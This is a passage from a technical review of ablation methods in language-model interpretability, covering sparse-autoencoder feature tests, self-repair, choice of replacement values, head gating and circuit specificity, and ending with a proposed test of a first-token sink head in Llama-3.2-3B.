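Sarkar and Deka set the causal threshold so that exactly 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary, or 328, would pass. The same calibration would give 2% for any model, so the figure does not mean that 98% of SAE features do nothing. Only the growth in causal features from one dictionary to the next is informative.

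That growth depends on the threshold. At three tenths of the original threshold, the number of causal features grew 12-fold, and at one tenth it grew 21-fold, faster than the number of active features. An appendix to the paper reports only 4.0- to 4.7-fold growth for thresholds between one quarter of the original and four times the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold figure.

The slower growth could also come from splitting. Suppose a feature's score is 1.5 times the threshold, and a wider dictionary splits it into two features, each with half that score. Neither reaches the threshold, so the count falls from one to zero, although the model relies on the same information. Sarkar and Deka use splitting to explain why the count fell to 171 at 65,536 features before rising again. Between the two largest dictionaries, the count nearly doubled, from 763 to 1,427, so it shows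 no clear sign of levelling off.

The score also predicts the effect of ablation only weakly. Its rank correlation with the effect of zero ablation was 0.36. For mean ablation it was 0.19, which is compatible with no relation. Sarkar and Deka's result is good evidence that counts of active features overstate how much a wider dictionary adds, but weak evidence about how many features the model depends on.

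### Features that stay silent

Ablating an inactive feature has no effect, even if its direction matters to the model. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) studies such cases in a toy model where the right answers are known. The model compresses 32 input variables into 8 numbers, then reconstructs the variables. It represents 22 well and drops the other 10. Bal trained SAEs on the 8 numbers and matched each variable to the SAE feature with the most similar direction, ignoring whether the two pointed the same or opposite ways.

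Bal distinguishes two ways in which a match can fail:

- A read-inert feature is not active when its variable is present, so ablating it changes nothing.
- A write-inert feature does not change its variable's output when an experimenter steers with it.

In a well-trained SAE, all 22 variables had a matching feature, but two of those features were never active when their variable was present, despite cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998. The toy model had saved space by storing pairs of variables in opposite directions along the same line, and the SAE had learned one direction for each line.

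For example, variable 1 might have the direction (1, 0) and variable 8 the direction (−1, 0), while the SAE has a single feature with the direction (1, 0). When variable 8 is present, the feature's activation would be −1, but the encoder passes on only positive activations, so it sets this one to zero. Ablating the feature then removes nothing. But steering the feature by setting its activation to −1 adds (−1, 0) to the vector, which is the direction of variable 8. Across five such pairs, steering moved the intended output 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs on average, while ablation had no effect.

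The "primary" feature in Gemma activates reliably on the word "primary", but steering with it does not make the model write that word.

A read-inert feature does not show whether the model uses the concept. The toy model does use variable 8, but the SAE's method of detecting it failed. Bal also tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a closely matching feature, and one of those features was read-inert. Seven matches are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

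### Nine features that a task depends on

Consistently active features can matter a great deal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on tasks where the answer depends on the prompt. In the Word Content task, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of words. For example, "produce" and "smell" together might mean "find". The model then sees the pair among unrelated words and has to give the label. The other tasks were copying from a random sequence, applying rules about made-up words, and translating single words after a few examples.

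For each task, Hoang and colleagues selected features that were active at the final token on at least 90% of examples, across many different prompts. They set all of these features to zero at once and left the rest of the model's vector unchanged. As a control, they removed the same number of other features that were active about as often and had similar average activation, and repeated this with 20 different sets. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%.

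| SAE type | Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without matched controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Word Content | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| TopK | Made-up rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| TopK | Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| TopK | Translation | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |
| ReLU | Word Content | 25 | 76.5% | 93.4% |
| ReLU | Made-up rules | 78 | 71.3% | 94.4% |
| ReLU | Copying | 5 | 95.7% | 98.3% |
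| ReLU | Translation | 27 | 89.9% | 98.7% |

The controls are a much closer comparison than the random heads or tokens in many of the earlier experiments, so this is strong evidence that activity alone does not explain the damage. A third type of SAE gave results similar to those of the TopK SAE. The effects were far smaller in the ReLU SAE, even though it decomposes vectors from the same layer of the same model. The importance of a set of features therefore depends partly on how the SAE divides up those vectors.

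The nine features' contribution is less clear. They are active on nearly every example, so they may supply something close to a constant. Replacing each with its average activation would test this. They may also serve several tasks, since the reported overlap implies that four of the five copying features are among the nine. Hoang and colleagues removed the nine features as a group and do not suggest that each one is necessary.

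Hoang and colleagues also removed single features in many contexts and compared how the model's output changed. Few features had the same effect every time. The effects of removing features linked to copying or rule-following mostly varied between contexts, which makes sense if a feature helps the model copy a different word in each prompt. Such a feature would probably get a low output score from Arad and colleagues, because it has no fixed list of words to promote. A low output score therefore suggests that a feature is hard to steer with, but not that the model can do without it.

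### Unstable features at the top of the ranking

A large ablation effect can be misleading too. Researchers often rank SAE features by how much setting each one to zero raises the model's prediction loss. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* tested whether the top features are stable by training several SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. A feature counted as recurring if another SAE had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

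In GPT-2, the features ranked as most important were less reproducible than features picked at random. On average, 47 of the top 50 did not recur in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

These sparse autoencoder (SAE) features activate strongly because of massive activations, which are a few enormous entries in some tokens' vectors. Massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variation between vectors along a single direction. An SAE can reproduce this direction with one feature that points along it, or with several features that point mostly in other directions, as long as their components perpendicular to it cancel out.

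Suppose the SAE has to reproduce a vector of length 100 along the main direction v. Let u be any direction at right angles to v, and let two features have the directions

0.2v + 0.98u and 0.2v − 0.98u

The two features each have an activation of 250. Each contributes 50 along v, for a total of 100, while their sideways parts along u, +245 and −245, cancel. If an experimenter ablates one feature, the SAE's output along v drops to 50, and the other feature's sideways part is no longer cancelled. The resulting error has a length of 250. If a single aligned feature had supplied the whole vector, ablating it would have produced an error of length 100.

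The choice of u is arbitrary, so another training run can use a different sideways direction and reproduce the vector equally well with a very different pair of features. A TopK SAE doesn't penalize such pairs, because it limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are.

The damage from ablating one of these features is a form of what Li and Janson call spoofing. Most of the damage comes from the sideways part that the ablation leaves behind. The researchers checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top feature, leaving the main direction intact. In four models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-7B, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage.

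In GPT-2, removing each of the top 50 features separately produced rises in loss that add up to 4.83. Removing a wider group of 455 features that point partly along the main direction all at once raised loss by only 2.39, presumably because this also removed most of their parts that point in other directions. Redundant components, such as GPT-2's name movers and their backups, show the opposite pattern, with joint removal raising loss by more than the sum of the separate removals.

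Penalizing total activation should discourage cancelling pairs, since the pair above needs a total of 500 and a single aligned feature needs only 100. When the researchers added such a penalty to GPT-2's SAE, the share of top-50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction accuracy.

In the main fix, the researchers subtract the main direction from the model's vectors, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back before passing the result to the model. The SAE's training objective stays the same. For an existing SAE, they suggest keeping the dictionary but excluding from the ranking any feature that points noticeably along the main direction. The table shows the share of the top 50 features that recur in another run.

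| Model | Ordinary ranking | Aligned features left out | SAE trained without the main direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.0% | 95.0% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.0% | 92.0% | 94.5% |

The two Gemma models in the study never had the problem, probably because the main direction accounts for less of their variation (70% and 78%). In the other models, its severity depends partly on the ablation method. When the researchers replaced each active feature's activation with another of its positive values instead of zero, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred even without the fix, compared with only 27.5% in Pythia-1.4B.

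The corrected rankings also gave better features for controlling verb agreement in three models. The researchers chose five features from the top 50 and altered them to make a model switch from "is" to "are" when the subject of a sentence became plural, but not when another noun did. Leaving the aligned features out of the ranking raised the success rate from zero to 9.0% in GPT-2, 31.9% in Pythia-1.4B and 4.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 64% to 65% with either ranking.

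## What a removal test can and cannot show

Many researchers treat ablation as the deciding test of whether a component matters. Kadem and Zheng (2026) defend this view in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, a review of experiments that remove or alter attention heads. They consider head ablation the strongest available way to find out which heads cause a behaviour, and write that "if removing a head degrades performance, that head must have been contributing causally."

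Ablation has an advantage over an attention map, which only records what happened in the intact model. An experimenter who removes a head can see what changes as a result. Kadem and Zheng also acknowledge that ablation can put a model into states that never occurred in training. But they overstate what the older papers found. They credit Jacovi and Goldberg with showing that only head ablation meets the criteria for faithfulness, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any simple explanation could be faithful on every input. Kadem and Zheng also exaggerate the share of heads that Michel and colleagues could remove from BERT, which was about 40%. In one passage, they describe Voita and colleagues as removing heads from a finished model, although the model was still being trained while its gates closed.

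Removal can mislead in both directions. A component that matters may look idle, and a dispensable one may look essential.

### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter language model at Google DeepMind. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured each layer's effect on the score of the model's top answer in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to that score. The total effect is how much the score changes when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt and later layers run on the changed input.

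The DeepMind researchers expected that ablating a layer would lower the top answer's score by at least as much as the layer directly contributed, because the ablation should also disrupt the later layers that read its output. For most prompts and layers, the score fell by less. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution while the others hardly changed. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. DeepMind had trained the model without dropout, a method that switches units off at random, so dropout cannot explain the effect.

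Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.3. Later layers have made up the other 0.7, which can happen in two ways.

| Situation | Head adds | Later layers add | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, head present | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Backup, head removed | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Eraser, head present | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Eraser, head removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

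Two mechanisms could explain why a head has a direct effect of 1.0 but an ablation effect of only 0.3. A backup component may start contributing once the head is removed, in which case the ablation understates what the head was supplying. Or an eraser component may subtract part of what the head writes and stop when the head is removed. In that case, the intact model never gained more than 0.3 from the head, and the direct effect overstates its contribution.

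Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested for self-repair on ordinary text by replacing the output of one head at a time in Pythia-1B across a million tokens. They ran similar tests in other model families. Later layers partly compensated for the loss of many heads, but the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's whole direct effect, so removing the head improved the prediction. A fixed correction factor therefore could not recover a head's contribution from its ablation effect.

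Part of the repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream's vector, so normalisation scales up everything that remains. If S and S′ are the numbers it divides by before and after the ablation, and no other component responds, then

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 10, a head contributes 0.3 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the score by 0.20 − 0.306, or about −0.11, so nearly two thirds of the head's effect does not show up. At a ratio of 1.05, the score rises by about 0.19, so removing a helpful head appears to help. Rushing and Nanda saw such increases when they zeroed a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalisation could compensate. They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this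 figure as rough.

Erasers also contribute to self-repair. Llama 7B's last feed-forward layer has 11,008 neurons, and in over 40% of the cases examined, the neuron that repaired the most made up for 10% of one head's direct effect. The neurons responsible differed between prompts. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. Ahmad and colleagues weakened and then reversed the signal in these core neurons, and measured what other units contributed at each step. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

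contribution = own + γλ

Here λ is 1 when the core's signal is normal, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and −1 when it is fully reversed. A unit with a negative γ, which they call a counterweight, contributes more as the core weakens. If own is 0.2 and γ is −0.5, the unit contributes −0.3 at λ = 1 (the intact model), 0.2 at λ = 0 and 0.7 at λ = −1. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases, without anything switching on.

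Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at λ = 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well. A backup that switched on only after a failure would more likely have shown a threshold. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the task about names, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect showed the same pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

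This is good evidence for one kind of self-repair, but most of it comes from one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose outputs promote or suppress words about truth. They attribute at most 4.5% of the repair to normalisation. This figure need not conflict with Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because replacing a neuron's activation with another ordinary value changes the length of the residual stream less than removing a head can.

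### Removing components together

Removing components together reveals backups that single removals miss, as with the name movers in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues also checked directly that the backups compensate for the loss. Removing the three name movers roughly tripled the backups' direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held the backups at their normal outputs so that they couldn't respond, the model's preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57. The backups were already contributing in the intact model, so they fit the description of a counterweight better than that of a dormant component.

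The control sets matched the name movers unusually closely. They were the 16 sets, out of 5,000 random sets of three heads, that came closest in depth, in damage to the task and in how much their removal changed the model's output. Removing them identified the known backup heads with a score of 0.40, where 0.5 is chance. Removing the name movers gave a score of about 0.94. The backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

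Outside this well-studied circuit, the method is less reliable. Gong and colleagues compared its rankings with measured repair in 12 tests covering four mechanisms. They agreed in direction in 11 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

Testing every combination of components is rarely practical either. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. A researcher therefore has to guess which components might replace the one under test. If removing them all together has no effect, the result rules out only those backups.

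### Idle inputs and saturated scores

A head that works on computer code can look useless on Wikipedia text, as one in Llama 2 7B does. Even within a single dataset, an average can hide a component's effect on some inputs, as overall accuracy did for neurons that respond to one class of image. Rushing and Nanda therefore measured each head on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. This works for heads that affect the output directly, but could miss heads that act by passing information to later layers.

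Accuracy can also be too coarse a measure, both at 0%, as on Huang's addition problems, and near 100%, as on Huang's copying task, where GPT-2 small got 99.5% right. Near 100%, a large loss would show up in accuracy, but a moderate one may not. If an ablation reduces the right word's probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the word is still the model's top choice, so accuracy doesn't change, even though the log probability falls by 0.41.

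### Replacements that mislead the model

A component can look essential because of the value the experimenter substitutes for its activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on the false version of the same statement. A value of 2 would not indicate either version. Zero is below even the false statement's value, so zeroing the neuron on the true statement removes its signal and also gives the model an exaggerated signal for "false".

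Ahmad and colleagues turn this into a formula. If m is the midpoint of the two activations, v is the replacement, and Δ is the other version's activation minus the current one, the ablation sets the signal to

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

For the true statement, replacing the activation with zero gives λ = 2(2 − 0) / (1 − 3) = −2, twice as far as a full reversal. If the two activations were 3 and 2.6, it would give λ = −14. For the false statement in the first pair, it gives λ = +2, which strengthens the correct signal. The same ablation can therefore harm one answer and help the other. Replacing activations with their mean is usually close to neutral across a balanced dataset, but when a pair's activations are nearly equal, even a small error in the replacement value changes λ by a large amount. With resample ablation, λ depends on which other input is drawn.

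Zero and mean ablation can give opposite results. In a small test on Gemma 2 2B in 2026, zeroing one head in layer 12 cut the activation of an SAE feature for repeated words by 57%. Replacing the head's output with its average raised the feature's activation by 7%.

The 57% drop may have occurred because the head's output was set to zero, which never happens when the model runs normally. Another possible explanation is that mean ablation removed very little. The average came from the test sequences, which all contained a repetition, so if the head responds to repetition in general, the average would preserve that response. An average over ordinary text would help to separate these explanations.

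The mean can also be a less natural replacement value than zero. Suppose a head writes 0 on nine texts out of ten and 10 on the tenth, and a later layer responds to anything above 0.5. The mean is 1, a value the head never writes, and it triggers the later layer on every text. Mean ablation therefore causes an error on nine texts out of ten, while zero ablation causes an error on only one.

Optimal ablation avoids choosing between them in advance. The constant that Li and Janson search for is

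a* = arg min over a of E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ]

M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, and M(x, a) is its output when the component is fixed at a. L measures the difference between the two outputs, and E averages that difference over the task's inputs. The search starts from the mean and improves it by gradient descent. In the example above, any constant below 0.5 would work.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than the best constant, which is the one the search finds. Zero and the mean are both constants that the search could have chosen. Resample ablation uses many values, and their average damage can't be lower than that of the best single value. The extra damage from these three methods is therefore spoofing.

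For the task about names, Li and Janson could make a more natural comparison by replacing a component's output with its output on the same sentence with other names. They ranked components by their effects under each method. The rank correlation with this comparison was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.828 for resample ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Optimal ablation came closest, and it does not require matched sentences.

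A small effect under optimal ablation means only that the model can do the task without the information the component carries about the input. The model may still need the component itself. The massive activations in Llama 2 7B, for example, would show almost no effect, although the model fails without them.

### Huang's misplaced ablation

An ablation can also remove the wrong quantity. Huang found code that zeroed part of a layer's output after the projection had mixed the heads together.

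Suppose two heads each produce one number, h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3, and a projection outputs (h₁ + h₂, h₁ − h₂), or (5, −1). Zeroing the first head before the projection gives (3, −3). Zeroing the first output instead gives (0, −1), which still contains part of the first head's contribution and has lost part of the second's.

To measure the consequences, Huang used a copying task. The model read four unrelated words and then the first three again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang generated 200 examples, used half to select heads and kept the other half for testing. The correlation of 0.057 between the two versions of the code, mentioned earlier, comes from the selection half. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model, the correlation was 0.001, and the two top-five lists again had no heads in common.

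With the correct version, three of the top five heads in GPT-2 small were in the first layer, one was in the second and one was in the last. The table shows the average fall in the log probability of the right word in the test half when heads were zeroed one at a time.

| Heads removed | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Top five from the selection half | 0.412 |
| Random sets of five | 0.029 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 |

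None of 1,000 random draws reached 0.412, nor did any of 1,000 draws from the same layers. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly identical in the two halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974. These heads have an unusual effect on the copying task.

Huang then tested whether the effect was specific to copying. Removing the same heads lowered the log probability of the right answer to addition problems by about two thirds as much as it had for copying. The difference between the two tasks was 0.139, which random sets of heads matched or exceeded 7.8% of the time. In a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to reporting whatever the result, the difference shrank to 0.056, and random sets matched or exceeded it 27.4% of the time. The larger run still showed an unusual effect on copying, but it did not support the claim that the effect was specific to copying. In DistilGPT2,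 the effect was clearly specific.

The result for GPT-2 small could easily reflect a general disruption. Huang used only zero ablation, and most of the top heads come so early that nearly every later layer receives altered input. An induction head depends on information that an earlier attention layer has moved, so the three heads in the first layer cannot be induction heads, and Huang doesn't claim that they are. Huang also averaged the effects of removing one head at a time, so the results don't show how well the model would perform without all five.

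### Fitting a gate to every head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, tested all of a model's heads together. They multiplied each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, froze the rest of the model and adjusted the gates to improve its predictions on a task. A gate may stay open because the head helps or simply because nothing pushes it to close. To distinguish these cases, they added a small term to the loss:

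loss = prediction loss − λ Σ logit(gate)

They fitted the gates once with a positive λ, which favours open gates, and once with a negative λ, which favours closed ones. Both runs began from the same gates, fitted without the extra term. Writing G⁺ and G⁻ for a head's gate in the two runs, they gave it three scores:

- facilitating: G⁻, because the gate stays open under pressure to close;
- interfering: 1 − G⁺, because the gate stays closed under pressure to open;
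- irrelevant: G⁺ × (1 − G⁻), because the gate follows the pressure.

A head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.10 scores 0.10, 0.05 and 0.855, so it counts as irrelevant.

In four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, about 63% of heads scored at least 0.5 for irrelevance on questions about syntax and 65% on common sense, but only 39% on mathematics. These shares were similar in all four models, but the heads that made them up changed when Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting from ten random starting points. On the syntax questions in Llama 3.1 8B, 68.5% of heads counted as facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.4% did in all ten. On mathematics, the figures were 75.0% and 25.3%.

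Redundancy would produce this pattern. If either of two heads is enough for a task, pressure to close gates will shut one at random and leave the other open, so the head labeled irrelevant will vary between runs. Each label is correct given the heads that remained in that run, but it doesn't show that the head has no function in the intact model.

The gates shrink outputs towards zero, so they are still a form of zero ablation. Nam and colleagues checked the labels by opening and closing gates in order of score, and the predictions changed as expected. The fitted gates were in place during this check, so it confirms each head's role in that configuration.

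### How consistent and specific circuits are

A circuit is a set of components that together produce a behaviour, and researchers usually test one by removing it. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether a circuit that passes this test is also consistent from one example to the next and specific to its task. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, science questions and the task about names.

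They scored every component on each of 1,000 examples per task, using a gradient-based estimate related to attribution patching, and kept the top 10% for each example. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of its examples. They built one set of circuits from whole attention heads and feed-forward layers, and another from single feed-forward neurons.

| Measure | Heads and layers | Neurons |
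|---|---|---|
| Median share of an example's circuit that is also in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and layers were consistent but hardly specific, and circuits made of neurons were the reverse. A second scoring method gave the same contrast. For most tasks, removing a circuit of heads and layers did more damage than removing a random set with the same number of heads and layers. But removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage, so a random control alone would have made the circuits look like explanations of their tasks.

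The gap of 0.7 points could partly reflect a floor. If removing either circuit brings accuracy down to chance, the two drops are equal however different the circuits are. But two tasks' circuits did overlap, sharing on average 56% of the components that appeared in either. For the same task, the circuits found by the two scoring methods shared only 23%, so the choice of method changed a circuit more than the choice of task did.

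### What the evidence can support

Huang separates five kinds of claim about a component, each stronger than the last. The descriptions and examples below fill in this scale.

| Claim | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The component varies with something of interest | Novelty heads attend to symbols that people look at |
| Decodability | A classifier can recover information from the component | DINOv2's outlier patches reveal the type of car |
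| Effect | Altering it changes the result more than altering matched components | Huang's five heads in GPT-2 small |
| Specific effect | The change is larger on this task than on others | The heads that Huang selected in DistilGPT2 |
| Mechanism | Interventions confirm what it reads, how it transforms this and what uses the output | The route from position to attention sink in GPT-2 |

The order is useful but not strict. Massive activations have a huge effect even though they are nearly the same for every text, so a classifier could learn almost nothing from them. A component can also contain readable information that the model doesn't use.

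One well-controlled experiment is enough to show that a component has an effect, but showing that it has no function would require ruling out every way it might matter. A researcher therefore has to limit the claim and test each likely exception.

The claim that a removal has no meaningful effect needs an equivalence margin, which is the largest effect that would count as negligible. Suppose the margin is a loss of 0.5 percentage points, and an ablation lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 1.1 to a gain of 0.7. The effect isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a loss larger than the margin. An interval from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 0.1 would support the claim. The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, as Wu and Summa did for generated images, because a margin chosen afterwards can be made wide enough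 to include almost any effect.

The other requirements follow from the failures above:

- Several replacements. Zero ablation can reveal a constant that mean and resample ablation preserve, while the other two can show whether a large effect depends on using zero.
- Joint removal. The test should include components with similar outputs and any that become more important once the component is gone.
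- Varied inputs. These should include the ones on which the component writes most, with a score that can still move in both directions.
- Matched controls. Components from the same layer with outputs of similar length show whether the effect is unusually small. A component already known to matter shows that the test could have detected an effect.
- A stated scope. The result applies to particular tasks in one trained model, at inference, and does not cover what the component did during training.

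### Testing one first-token sink head

Li and Subramani describe a head that would make a good test case. In Llama-3.2-3B, only 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers. One of the three attention heads, head 10 in layer 4, gives the first token 7.9 times as much attention as it gives the rest of the prompt. Its place in all six circuits suggests that it matters, even though its attention map looks like that of a no-op.

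The head's attribution scores are a reason for caution. They multiply a gradient by the difference between the head's outputs on the original prompt and on an altered one. A head that always writes the same vector would score zero, so this one probably writes something that depends on the prompt. About 11% of its attention also goes to tokens other than the first, which may be enough for a useful contribution.

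A researcher who still suspects that the head does nothing should first specify what they mean to remove, because removing the first token's value vector, the head's whole output or the attention that the first token absorbs can give different results. A reasonable claim would be that zeroing the head's output raises the prediction loss by less than 0.01 on prose, code and mathematics. The 0.01 margin is only an example, and someone who wants to prune the head might choose a different one.

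The next step is to confirm that the code zeroes this head's slice of the input to the output projection and leaves the other heads' slices unchanged. The test can then compare zero, mean and resample ablation on each kind of text. The results should include separate figures for the tokens where the head attends least to the first token, since it is most likely to be working there. Other heads in layer 4 with output vectors of similar length can serve as controls.

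Different results would point to different explanations.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Every replacement stays within the margin | The tested texts don't require the head's output, or something else makes up for it |
| Only zero ablation does harm | The head supplies a constant that later layers need |
| Zeroing the first token's value is harmless, but zeroing the head is not | The useful output comes from other tokens |
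| Hiding the first token does harm, but zeroing the head does not | The first token keeps unwanted output small |
| The harm occurs only on code | The head is inactive on the other texts |

If every replacement stays within the margin, the researcher still has to look for backups. The most obvious candidates are other sink heads active on the same tokens, and heads in later layers whose effect grows when head 10 is removed. Removing these candidates, first with head 10 intact and then with it removed, would show whether losing head 10 matters more when they are gone. Holding later layers at their normal outputs would also show whether they had been compensating.

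If the effect stays within the margin in those tests too, the evidence supports only the conclusion that Llama-3.2-3B can predict these kinds of text about equally well without the output of head 10 in layer 4. The head may still matter for long answers, where small errors can accumulate. Testing this would require a separate experiment on generated text.
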